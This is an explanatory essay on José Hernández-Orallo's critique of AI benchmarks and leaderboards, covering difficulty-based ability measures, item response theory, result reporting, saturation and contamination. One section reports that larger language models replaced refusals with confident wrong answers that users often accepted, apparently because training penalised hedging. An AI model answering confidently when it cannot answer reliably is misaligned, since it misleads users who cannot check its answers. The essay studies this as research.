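# José Hernández-Orallo's critique of AI benchmarks and leaderboards

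## The argument: why an average score does not measure ability

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, argues that an AI system's average score on a test is a poor guide to what the system can do. The average depends on both the system and the test's mix of easy and hard questions, so the same system can get a different average if the mix changes. He would rather evaluators measure abilities, meaning how hard a problem of a given kind can get before the system begins to fail at it.

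Hernández-Orallo is Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and a professor on partial leave from the Universitat Politècnica de València. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) is about evaluating natural and artificial intelligence within one framework. It won a Prose Award from the Association of American Publishers. He also co-founded a monthly newsletter on AI evaluation.

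### What goes into the average

AI researchers mostly track progress by comparing systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. ImageNet, for example, is a large collection of photographs, and a system has to pick the right label for each one. Each question or task is called an item. Researchers usually report one aggregate score for the whole benchmark, in most cases the percentage of items the system got right. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by that score. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed, Escobar and colleagues note in *Evaluation*, an encyclopedia entry, that the website Papers with Code gathered results for hundreds of benchmarks. They also give a good reason for using shared benchmarks, which is that designers cannot pick test data that favor their own system when all systems are tested on the same data.

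Now sort the items by difficulty. Let $w(d)$ be the share of items at difficulty level $d$, and $p(d)$ the share of those items that the system answers correctly. The aggregate score is

$$S = \sum_d w(d)\,p(d)$$

The average combines the system's success rates $p(d)$ with weights $w(d)$ set by whoever put the test together, who may not have considered difficulty. In the summer-school lecture *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) wrote the same average problem by problem, weighting each result by the probability of meeting that problem. The average is undefined until someone specifies those probabilities.

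In an interview with Barbara Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (2025), he explained the point using addition. The claim that someone can add needs to be made precise, because nobody can do every addition; some are too long ever to finish. One way is to assume a distribution of sums and average the person's results over it, but that average is not much use to someone who doesn't know which sums will come up tomorrow. The other way is to order the sums by difficulty and find the level at which the person stops succeeding. His example is a person who can add "up to 5 digits" in ten seconds. Knowing this, one can more or less predict the person's result on a new sum, whatever mix of sums comes up. He admits that the number of digits is only a proxy for difficulty, since 11111 + 22222 is long but easy.

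(In the same interview he complained that ChatGPT could write a proof as a poem and then fail to add five numbers. That was a remark about the chatbots of the time and is now history. The argument doesn't lean on it.)

An invented case makes the effect of the mix easy to see. A test has 80 short sums, of five digits or fewer, and 20 eight-digit sums. System A solves everything up to five digits and nothing longer. System B is right 80% of the time at any length. A scores 80 × 1 + 20 × 0 = 80, B scores 80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.8 = 80, and on a leaderboard they tie. Change the proportions and leave both systems alone:

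| Short sums / eight-digit sums | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 80 / 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 80% |

A leads in the first row and trails by thirty points in the last, but in every row it is the better choice for someone who needs three-digit sums done without error.

The argument applies only when success falls as difficulty rises. System B gets 80% of sums right whatever their length, so "80%" describes it well on any mix of sums, while "up to *n* digits" would be false for every *n*. Whether real systems behave more like A or more like B is an empirical question.

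Hernández-Orallo expects something closer to A, at least for general systems. He grants Steffen that difficulty is partly subjective, since making coffee is easy for a person and hard for a machine, while a complex integral may be the reverse. Within a single task, though, he sees people and language models struggling in similar places. Both do worse at addition, for example, as the numbers get longer. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which draws on his work, adds the condition that human and AI errors correlate if one finds a good proxy for difficulty. The number of digits is an easy proxy to find for addition, but it is much less obvious what the proxy would be for legal advice or humour.

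### Performance and capability

The argument rests on a distinction between performance, meaning how well a system did on a particular set of items, and capability, a property of the system that explains and predicts its success on items of a given kind and difficulty. (Hernández-Orallo uses "ability" in the same sense.) In *Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate the distinction with negation. If a system can handle sentences with a single "not", filling the test with double negatives lowers its performance but doesn't change its capability to resolve simple negation.

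In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), John Burden, a colleague at Cambridge, grants that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test. But if the items were all trivial, neither system is any good. And two systems that both score 99% may differ greatly in capability if the test has no items hard enough to separate them. For a maze-solving system, he suggests instead reporting the size of maze it can reliably solve, which should not change when the evaluator adds more large mazes to the test.

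A capability is harder to measure than an average score because it has to be inferred, which requires a theory of what makes items hard. Burden considers the worry that capabilities are "reified" abstractions, labels that evaluators mistake for things. He replies that science uses many unobservable constructs, such as gravity, and that a construct is justified when people share an understanding of it and a test of it measures what it is meant to measure. He gives particular weight to whether the construct helps predict results on another test. This seems the right standard, and it counts against careless claims about capabilities as much as against averages, since a capability estimate is no improvement on an average score unless it predicts new results better.

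A reader who distrusts constructs such as ability can still accept part of the argument. Given the success rates $p(d)$ at each difficulty and the weights $w(d)$ for a new mix of difficulties, one can calculate the new average without any theory of mind or ability. But one can't recover the success rates from the published average.

### Item response theory

Psychologists who test people have long had a tool for separating the test-taker from the test. Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. In the version that Hernández-Orallo sets out in his lecture, the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

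$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises, and $c$ is the chance of a lucky guess. If guessing is impossible ($c = 0$), a test-taker's ability is the difficulty at which they succeed half the time. With guessing, the chance of success at that difficulty rises to halfway between $c$ and 1.

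His example item has $a = 1.5$, $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$. A test-taker of ability 1 has about a 14% chance of getting it right, one of ability 3 has a 55% chance, and one of ability 5 about 96%. Below ability 1 and above ability 5, the curve is nearly flat, so the item is informative about test-takers near level 3 but almost useless for telling a 7 from a 9. This is why an adaptive test moves on to harder items after a correct answer and uses those that discriminate best around the level still in doubt.

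The statistician estimates both the abilities and the difficulties, so nobody has to supply the difficulties beforehand. The estimates are the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per test-taker and one column per item. In the invented example, system A would get a very steep curve that drops somewhere between five and eight digits. System B would get a flat line, indicating no meaningful ability on this scale. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), a paper from Hernández-Orallo's group, turned this contrast into a separate measure called generality. A general system should solve almost all the easy problems before it starts solving the hard ones, and a system with scattered successes scores low on generality even if its total is respectable.

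IRT derives its scale from the sample, a weakness that matters more for machines than for people. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* states that all its indicators depend on the set of AI systems and the set of problems analysed. Adding ten stronger systems makes an item that looked hard look easier. If every system in the sample fails an item, the data put no upper limit on its difficulty. This is tolerable with people because one year's school-leavers are much like the next year's, but the population of AI systems turns over in months, and many of the systems are variants of one another.

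*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits this kind of curve to the scores of many models on whole benchmarks, and its ranking of the models broadly matches what users report. The paper suggests that it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on those yet, so most of the data points lie on the flat lower part of the curve, which gives little information about where the midpoint is.

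### Looking for a scale that holds still

Hernández-Orallo had begun by trying to build a scale that needs no population of test-takers. His C-test of the late 1990s (the C is for comprehension) looks much like an IQ test, with series to continue, but it bases the difficulty of its exercises on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a series by, roughly, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A series that repeats one letter needs a very short program, and one that interleaves two changing patterns needs a longer one. The page for his later project anYnt (*Anytime Universal Intelligence*) lists the papers behind the test, including "A Formal Definition of Intelligence Based on an Intensional Variant of Algorithmic Complexity", written with Minaya-Collado in 1998. The C-test gave his argument a measure of difficulty that someone can calculate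 before any human or machine has seen the item.

The C-test did not deal with specialisation. In his OECD chapter *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo reports that when researchers got hold of intelligence-test problems, including letter series, they built systems that excelled at those problems and could do nothing else. A sound scale of difficulty does not protect a test against programs written for its type of exercise. The June 2026 issue of the AI Evaluation Digest, a newsletter he co-founded, discusses SuperARC, a new test that follows the C-test's approach. Its developers found that frontier language models are not getting better at it. The Digest speculates that the training behind step-by-step reasoning makes models worse at compression, but adds that the deeper reasons remain unclear and that human results would help.

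"Evaluation in artificial intelligence: from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement" (2017), which grew out of the 2014 lecture, sets out the argument most fully. It added the distinction between testing tasks and testing abilities, which Hernández-Orallo traces to two old definitions of AI. John McCarthy defined AI as the making of intelligent machines, which would suggest testing for intelligence. Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines do tasks that would need intelligence in a person, and researchers who follow him test the tasks. But a system can often do the task without the intelligence. Hernández-Orallo describes the "big switch", a program that recognises which of a small set of public problems it is facing and then applies a ready-made solution. More commonly, researchers study a benchmark and build what they have learnt into the system, so the score is in a way a measure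 of the researchers. In the lecture, he also advises evaluators to choose items whose results will be informative, since easy items waste effort on strong systems and hard items waste it on weak ones.

*The Measure of All Minds*, which came out the same year, widened the set of test-takers to include animals and people. He begins its chapter on machines, *The Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), with a forecast by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson that the field would follow two paths, one towards specialised systems and one towards general ones. He told Steffen that the book is mostly about what does not work, and in it he declines even to define intelligence. It does propose a universal scale of difficulty, based on the idea that sufficiently general systems will find many of the same things hard. He told her he hoped experiments would begin to bear this out.

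"AI Evaluation: On Broken Yardsticks and Measurement Scales" (2020) extended the argument to how benchmarks change over time. Hernández-Orallo presented it at *META-EVAL-2020*, an AAAI workshop in New York on how the field evaluates its own evaluations. Once a benchmark is out, researchers design and train their systems for it rather than for the general task. Scores rise quickly, the benchmark stops separating the best systems (it is "saturated"), and a harder one replaces it. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, published the same year, Hernández-Orallo discussed this cycle under the name "challenge-solve-and-replace", a phrase he takes from the linguist David Schlangen. For example, SuperGLUE replaced the language benchmark GLUE, and CIFAR-100 replaced the image benchmark CIFAR-10. Each replacement starts a new scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* cites "Broken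 Yardsticks" for the point that measurements of human performance on the old benchmark are of little use for the new one.

Scores from different benchmarks can't be sensibly averaged either. Hernández-Orallo's example in the OECD chapter is 90% on ImageNet, 72% on a set of pronoun puzzles and 570 points in Pac-Man. Converting each score to a percentage of the human average doesn't solve this, because people vary much more on some tests than on others. He asks for an intrinsic scale, one that doesn't depend on the population tested. His group later attempted this with the 18 demand scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Such a scale can be set by agreement, as many units are, without first making a discovery about the nature of mind. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* compares it to horsepower, a unit that James Watt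 introduced and that people can apply to both a mill and a light bulb.

### When an average is good enough

An obvious objection is that the average score is sometimes exactly what a developer wants to know. For example, a company that builds a system to read postcodes can test it on a fair sample of the envelopes it will have to sort. The weights in the formula are then the same in the test as in use, so the test score is the expected score in use, and the company doesn't need to consider difficulty separately.

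Hernández-Orallo agrees. In his lecture, he recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing machines for awareness, adopts this rule. The OECD chapter makes an exception for standardised tasks such as driving. In *Panel 6* (2021), his slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, Hernández-Orallo says that aggregate performance is useful if new tasks come from the same distribution as the test and the operating conditions stay the same, but adds that "this is almost never the case!"

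The slides give no figures to support "almost never", and the claim looks too strong for narrow industrial systems. Many of these do the same job on similar inputs over time, and if the inputs change slowly, an engineer can test a fresh sample and recalculate the average. The claim is much more plausible for a general-purpose chatbot. Users can give it any problem they like, they try harder ones as they learn what it can do, and each user brings a different mix, so no single weighting of benchmark problems can match them all. A hospital and a school considering a chatbot that scores 80% on a leaderboard would each need to know which problems it gets wrong.

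## What he and others observed in leaderboards and published results

The results that AI developers publish seldom show users which problems a system gets wrong. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) made this complaint in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a *Science* article with Hernández-Orallo as the last of sixteen authors. Their main example comes from an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of a system that sorted photographs of faces into male and female. The system was right 90% of the time, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The same system's accuracy would have been much higher on a test made up entirely of light-skinned faces.

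Averages can mislead in the same way when someone compares a system with people. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that beat six radiologists at breast cancer screening overall, yet missed some cancers that all six caught. The researchers couldn't easily explain these misses. A clinic that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists, even though the breakdown gives it a good reason to use both.

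Some benchmarks also average over tasks that have little in common. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, gives understanding sports the same weight as causal reasoning. The title of the BIG-bench paper refers to quantifying the "capabilities" of language models, but Hernández-Orallo, one of its many co-authors, remarks on his website that "we do not measure capabilities (only performance) there despite the title!"

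Burnell and colleagues ask researchers to break results down by the item features that affect success, and benchmark designers to vary those features systematically and label them. They also want researchers to release every system's result on every item, along with the information about each item. The item-by-item results are probably the most valuable, because others can use them to make breakdowns the original researchers never thought of.

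The authors admit that labelling items takes a lot of work and that small slices of data can mislead. If an evaluator compares fifty groups at the usual 5% threshold, two or three will look bad by luck alone. The authors recommend choosing the important features beforehand where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons. They also accept that privacy sometimes rules out releasing the results.

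### Whether reporting has changed

Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), a survey of programming benchmarks, found that 16.7% had public experimental results, 3.3% had partial ones and 80.0% had none. The two sources don't show a trend, since one covers papers across AI and the other covers benchmarks in a single field. Within the survey, the share of benchmarks that had released their prompts (the exact instructions given to the model) rose from 69% (140 of 204) in the 2024 count to 74% (233 of 315) in the 2025 count.

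There are some better examples. The developers of HELM, a large evaluation of language models, released item-by-item results for the whole benchmark. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has started "Every Eval Ever", a standard format and growing dataset for evaluation results, which AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) presents as a response to costly and fragmented data. (Hernández-Orallo is one of eight contributors to the Digest, so its opinions are the newsletter's and not necessarily his.)

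The leading models are harder to compare because their developers, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), have no common set of benchmarks and publish results on the ones that show their own model's strengths. Benchmarks with similar names are also easy to confuse. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, for example, are different programming tests. When a developer publishes no score on a well-known benchmark, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the test or withheld the result.

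*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) looked for public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found them for only 23.3% of the possible pairs. Not all of the missing scores are suspicious, since few people run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. But a buyer comparing two models may find few benchmarks with scores for both, and even fewer with a breakdown of the results.

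Burnell told VentureBeat in *Rethinking AI benchmarks* that knowing ChatGPT scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam isn't enough to decide whether to trust it with legal work, because the tasks it fails might be important or common. Melanie Mitchell, another of the *Science* authors, doubts that journals and conferences can fix how results are reported by themselves. She points out in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study: Rethinking how we report AI research* that much of AI development happens in industry, and suggests that the next step may be regulatory approval like that required for medical products.

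### Chasing the record

Burnell and colleagues partly blame a research culture built around beating the state of the art (SOTA), the best score reported so far on a benchmark. Fernandez-Llorca and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarking in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and also concluded that cultural, commercial and competitive pressures often put SOTA performance ahead of broader concerns. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of which datasets machine learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020, found that work was concentrating on fewer and fewer of them.

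*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) examines who sets records on AI benchmarks. It covers about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from the website Papers with Code, with each result linked to the paper behind it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues grouped researchers and institutions into communities, using more than co-authorship to link them, and looked at which communities raised the best score. Communities that spanned several institutions, mixed academia with industry, or kept returning to a benchmark were more likely to do so.

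This is weak evidence for Hernández-Orallo's suspicion that a benchmark score partly measures the researchers. A group that submits ten times has ten chances at a record, and persistence may also lead to methods that work well elsewhere. The study describes who improved the scores but doesn't test whether the record-breaking systems were more capable outside the benchmark. Its authors also warn against extrapolating beyond the popular benchmarks they selected.

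A record score also leaves out what it cost. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, another paper that Hernández-Orallo co-authored, list eight resources that go into an AI system: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation (such as teaching a robot), computation, network and time. In the simplest case, the value of a system to a particular user is

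$$U = B(\psi) - \sum_x C_x(r_x)$$

where $\psi$ is the system's performance, $B$ is what that performance is worth to the user, and $C_x(r_x)$ is the cost to the user of the amount $r_x$ of resource $x$. A leaderboard reports only $\psi$. A large company may gladly pay for much more computing to get a small improvement that is useless to a startup, so the two can rank the same systems differently.

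When there is no agreed way to combine costs and benefits into one number, Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors look for the Pareto front. A system is on the front if no other system is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. They applied this to five versions of DeepMind's game-playing program, starting with AlphaGo Fan, which played the professional Go player Fan Hui. They compared the versions on playing strength, computation and human help, and measured human help by the strength of the players the program had learnt from. AlphaGo Zero, which learnt without human games, was stronger than AlphaGo Fan, needed less computation and used no human help, so AlphaGo Fan was no longer on the front. AlphaGo Zero stayed on it, as did AlphaGo Lee, the version that played Lee Sedol.

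AlphaZero, the most celebrated of the five, wasn't on the front either. The authors explain that it could play chess and shogi as well as Go, and their plot had no axis for generality. This is a fair answer, but it also shows how much the result depends on the choice of dimensions. The computation figures are rough too, because the authors had to convert between types of chip (they treated one of Google's second-generation AI chips as equal to 36 graphics processors). They left out software and expert knowledge because some of the DeepMind papers gave too little detail about them.

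These omissions are probably the paper's most useful finding. The paper also reviews the publications behind 20 systems for playing Atari games, another popular test at the time. Nearly all fully reported performance, but none reported the hardware. The paper did find more concern for efficiency in the later Atari work.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, made a related complaint about the benchmarking industry in October 2026. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than anyone has of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

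### Saturation

If enough researchers try to beat the same record, the best systems end up with nearly the same score and the benchmark is saturated. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) tracked more than 1,600 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, and found that many quickly approached saturation and many others were never widely used.

The most detailed study of saturation in language model benchmarks is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026). They started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports by major developers, and with others from widely cited benchmark papers. They filtered these and added more to fill gaps, ending with 60 text-only benchmarks. They judged 29 to have high or very high saturation.

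To see what "half are saturated" means, one has to look at the formula. Let $s_1$ be the best score on a benchmark, $s_5$ the fifth best and $n$ the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores, and then a saturation index between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S_{\text{index}} = e^{-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2}$$

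A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, which means that the gap is smaller than about 0.6 of its standard error.

The formula has $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator, where a statistics textbook would have $n$. If a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%, the formula gives a standard error of 4 percentage points and an index of 0.78, so the benchmark is saturated. With $n$ in place of $\sqrt{n}$, the standard error is 0.4 points, the two-point gap is almost five times the standard error, and the index is practically zero.

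Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of $n$ so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. They found that switching to $n$ keeps the benchmarks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same one of the five saturation bands. The switch can only lower the index, so the textbook formula, which uses $n$, would classify fewer benchmarks as saturated. The textbook formula isn't necessarily right, because scores also vary with prompts and test set-ups, but the comparison shows that the order of the benchmarks is much more trustworthy than the headline count of 29.

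Test size and age were the two consistent predictors of saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but the index includes the number of items, so a larger benchmark automatically gets a lower index for the same gap. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend wasn't statistically significant by itself.

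Akhtar and colleagues also report that keeping test items private did not protect benchmarks from saturation. The Digest repeated this in its February issue without mentioning that the study had only four private benchmarks, against 56 public ones. Four are too few to show that privacy makes no difference. Nor should privacy be expected to prevent saturation altogether. A private test can stop developers from training on its questions, but models that become better at the task will still do well on it.

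Saturation by itself shows only that a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Akhtar and colleagues stress that it can be good news, because the models may have mastered the task if the test is valid and the scores are near its ceiling. But their index doesn't require high scores, so five models clustered at 30% would also count as saturated. The researchers would call that "stagnation" and wouldn't take it to mean that any model had solved the task.

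Faults in a benchmark can also keep models' scores close together. SWE-bench Verified gives models real software problems and checks their fixes by running tests. OpenAI found that some of those tests reject correct fixes, and that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the material in training. Faulty tests like these can keep a model's score below 100% even when its fixes are correct. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality issues, including wrong answers and biased samples, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older, and the study can't separate the effects of age and quality.

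Saturation is weaker support for Hernández-Orallo's argument than it first appears. Language models have plainly improved, and that must explain some of the crowding at the top. The rest may come from tuning to the test or from bad items, and an average score can't distinguish these causes. A breakdown by difficulty would at least show whether the models were failing the hardest items or some supposedly easy ones.

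Humanity's Last Exam, one of the harder benchmarks written since, is a set of expert-level academic questions. When its paper appeared in *Nature*, Hernández-Orallo noted the publication on his website and praised a commentary by Katie Collins and Josh Tenenbaum on the benchmark's limitations. The Digest argued more directly that nobody needs super-advanced academic questions to find out where current systems fail. It was discussing AI Gamestore, a set of 100 AI-generated video games on which models failed badly at remembering things. In November 2025, Hernández-Orallo gave a talk at Stanford called "Eleven things we should NOT measure in AI".

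### Hardt's defence of rankings

The main reply to this criticism comes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who grants much of it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) goes through the standard charges, including that researchers game benchmarks and build models that exploit quirks in the data. But Hardt thinks benchmarks have worked in one important respect, by ranking models in the right order.

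Hardt's best evidence that model rankings carry over between datasets comes from image recognition. In a text with the same title as the book, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he reports that models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on many other datasets. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies don't carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

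This is compatible with the formula for the average score. If one system has a higher success rate than another at every level of difficulty, it will have the higher average whatever the mix of items. The order can change only if one system is better on easy items and the other on hard ones. Hardt's evidence suggests that this was rare among the main ImageNet models. If so, leaderboards could guide research well even though nobody should take their percentages at face value.

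This is less clear for language models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes earlier work, including a paper Hardt co-authored, "Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings", in which the order of models often changed a lot between related tasks. One reason is that developers prepare their models for different kinds of test. The remedy is to give every model the same practice on a task before testing it. The 2026 paper does this through reinforcement learning at test time, a method that needs no separate training data. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical problems, before this practice, but the two rankings agreed much better afterwards.

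Giving every model the same extra practice before the test makes the ranking meaningful again, but the ranking then reflects how good the models are after that practice. This is useful to a researcher comparing methods or a company that plans to train a model further. Someone who uses the model as it comes needs to know how it does without the practice. Public leaderboards mostly don't apply the correction.

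A single ranking can also hide differences between users. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), researchers split head-to-head comparisons of models by language and type of task. The results within these groups were more lopsided than when the comparisons were split at random or by the hour, so which model wins depends partly on the user's language and task.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would address only part of Hernández-Orallo's critique, because he wants to predict whether a system will succeed on a given problem. The face classifier could have been the best on the market and would still have misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. Hardt's evidence supports using benchmarks to guide progress, but a hospital needs to know that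 a system is ready for use.

Everyone interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) used benchmarks to compare models, but few took a score as an absolute signal, and they relied on other measures when making decisions. They gave bad scores more weight than good ones, and a bad score sometimes ended a model's development. One interviewee had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Another was nervous about companies that did, and recommended bringing in test users first.

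## Experiments on single questions: difficulty, reliability and leaked tests

With item-by-item results, an evaluator can check whether a model's failures are on the hardest items, as one would hope, or scattered among easy ones. The evaluator can also separate wrong answers from refusals, which matters a great deal to a user who cannot check the answers.

### Better averages without a safe range

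In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, with Hernández-Orallo as last author, tested 32 language models in this way. Ten came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. All came out between 2020 and 2023, so the results for particular models are dated. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue a text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often using human feedback.

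The items covered five domains:

- additions of up to 100 digits
- anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- questions about the largest city within some distance of another city
- science questions from basic to graduate level
- practical jobs with text, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order

Zhou and colleagues gave the models every item in 15 different phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

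The researchers needed a measure of difficulty that didn't depend on the models. They counted the carries for addition and the letters for anagrams, and used how well known the city was for questions about cities. They combined the amount of text with the amount of editing for the text-editing tasks, and already had human ratings for the science questions. They then asked people recruited online how hard the items looked, and used the replies to put all five domains on one scale from 0 to 100. A score is the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores about 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores about 50.

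Models gave fewer correct answers as questions got harder for people, and the correlations were high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. This supports Hernández-Orallo's expectation that models and people struggle with similar questions. But the models weren't reliable on easy questions, as someone who can add "up to 5 digits" would be. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on the easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

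Average scores rose, but users still couldn't identify a range of easy questions on which they could trust the model. This is a problem for leaderboards and, to a lesser extent, for Hernández-Orallo's alternative. If a model's success rate falls slowly from 85% on easy questions to 20% on hard ones, reporting only the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time also hides its errors on easy questions. Users also need to know how steeply the success rate falls. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the group's earlier generality measure and found no clear improvement with larger or more heavily trained models.

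They also sorted the answers into correct, wrong and "avoidant", meaning the model refused or produced something that wasn't an answer. Avoidance fell sharply from the early GPT models to the later ones and almost disappeared in GPT-4, but wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show this. Suppose an old model gets 30 of 100 items right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Accuracy doubles, but the share of failures that are wrong answers rather than avoidant ones rises from 29% (20 of 70) to 88% (35 of 40).

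Many of the old models' avoidant answers were just irrelevant text, so they are not much evidence of caution, though nobody acts on irrelevant text. In a second survey, participants judged whether a model's answer was correct, and they often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. The risk of accepting a wrong answer was low only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

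Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused this by aiming for more correct answers on benchmarks and by penalising hedging in training. That is plausible, because a leaderboard that counts only correct answers gives zero for both "I don't know" and a mistake, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

One weakness is that even the easiest questions in some domains may be hard, so a model that fails them has not necessarily failed an easy question. The three city questions printed in the article all have difficulties above 90, because few people know, for example, the largest city within 98 km of Altea. The authors acknowledge that difficulty values run high in some domains and attribute this to most participants being non-experts.

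### Simple questions in 2026

Current models do far better on simple questions but still make mistakes. The best recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that tested 18 models on 544 prompts most people would find easy. Ryan Burnell, who led the *Science* article on reporting, is a co-author. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

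Kelly and colleagues scored the models in several ways. The usual score is the share of prompts a model gets right on a single attempt, and the five best models got 96% to 98%. The loosest score requires only one success within a family, and all five got 100%. The strictest score requires the model to succeed consistently, over repeated attempts and across the variants. The five models' strictest scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got the top score. Across all 18 models, the gap between the loosest and strictest scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

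Part of this gap is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, will get four attempts in a row right only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time. The strict score is still useful, because an automated system may have to repeat the same small task thousands of times, and its owner wants to know how often it will fail.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols. The 2024 study used only text, so its results can't be compared directly with these. But a model that gets 96% of simple questions right is much more reliable on them than one that gets less than 60%, and the claim that models have no easy range at all looks out of date for text. A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that a high average doesn't guarantee that a model will get an easy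 question right every time.

Running a test more than once can also change how models rank. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run. A leaderboard based on a single successful run would have ranked them among the best.

### Leaked items and rewritten items

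Zhou and colleagues put their data in a password-protected file to keep web crawlers from collecting it. They wanted to prevent contamination, which occurs when test items or close variants of them appear in a system's training data. A contaminated model may give a memorized answer to a question it couldn't have solved.

Some overlap between training data and test questions is unavoidable. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) point out in *Contamination Budget* that nobody can expect a model to name the capital of France if its training data never mentioned it. But with addition, remembering one sum doesn't help a model solve another.

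Evaluators can check whether a model has memorised a test by changing the numbers, names or wording in the questions and giving the model both versions. They take a lower score on the rewritten version as a sign that the model had memorised the originals, but rewriting may also change how hard the questions are. Hernández-Orallo and three colleagues addressed this problem in a 2024 workshop paper, "Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination". He and two of those colleagues presented "Distilling the Effects of Language Model Contamination" at the ECAI conference the same year.

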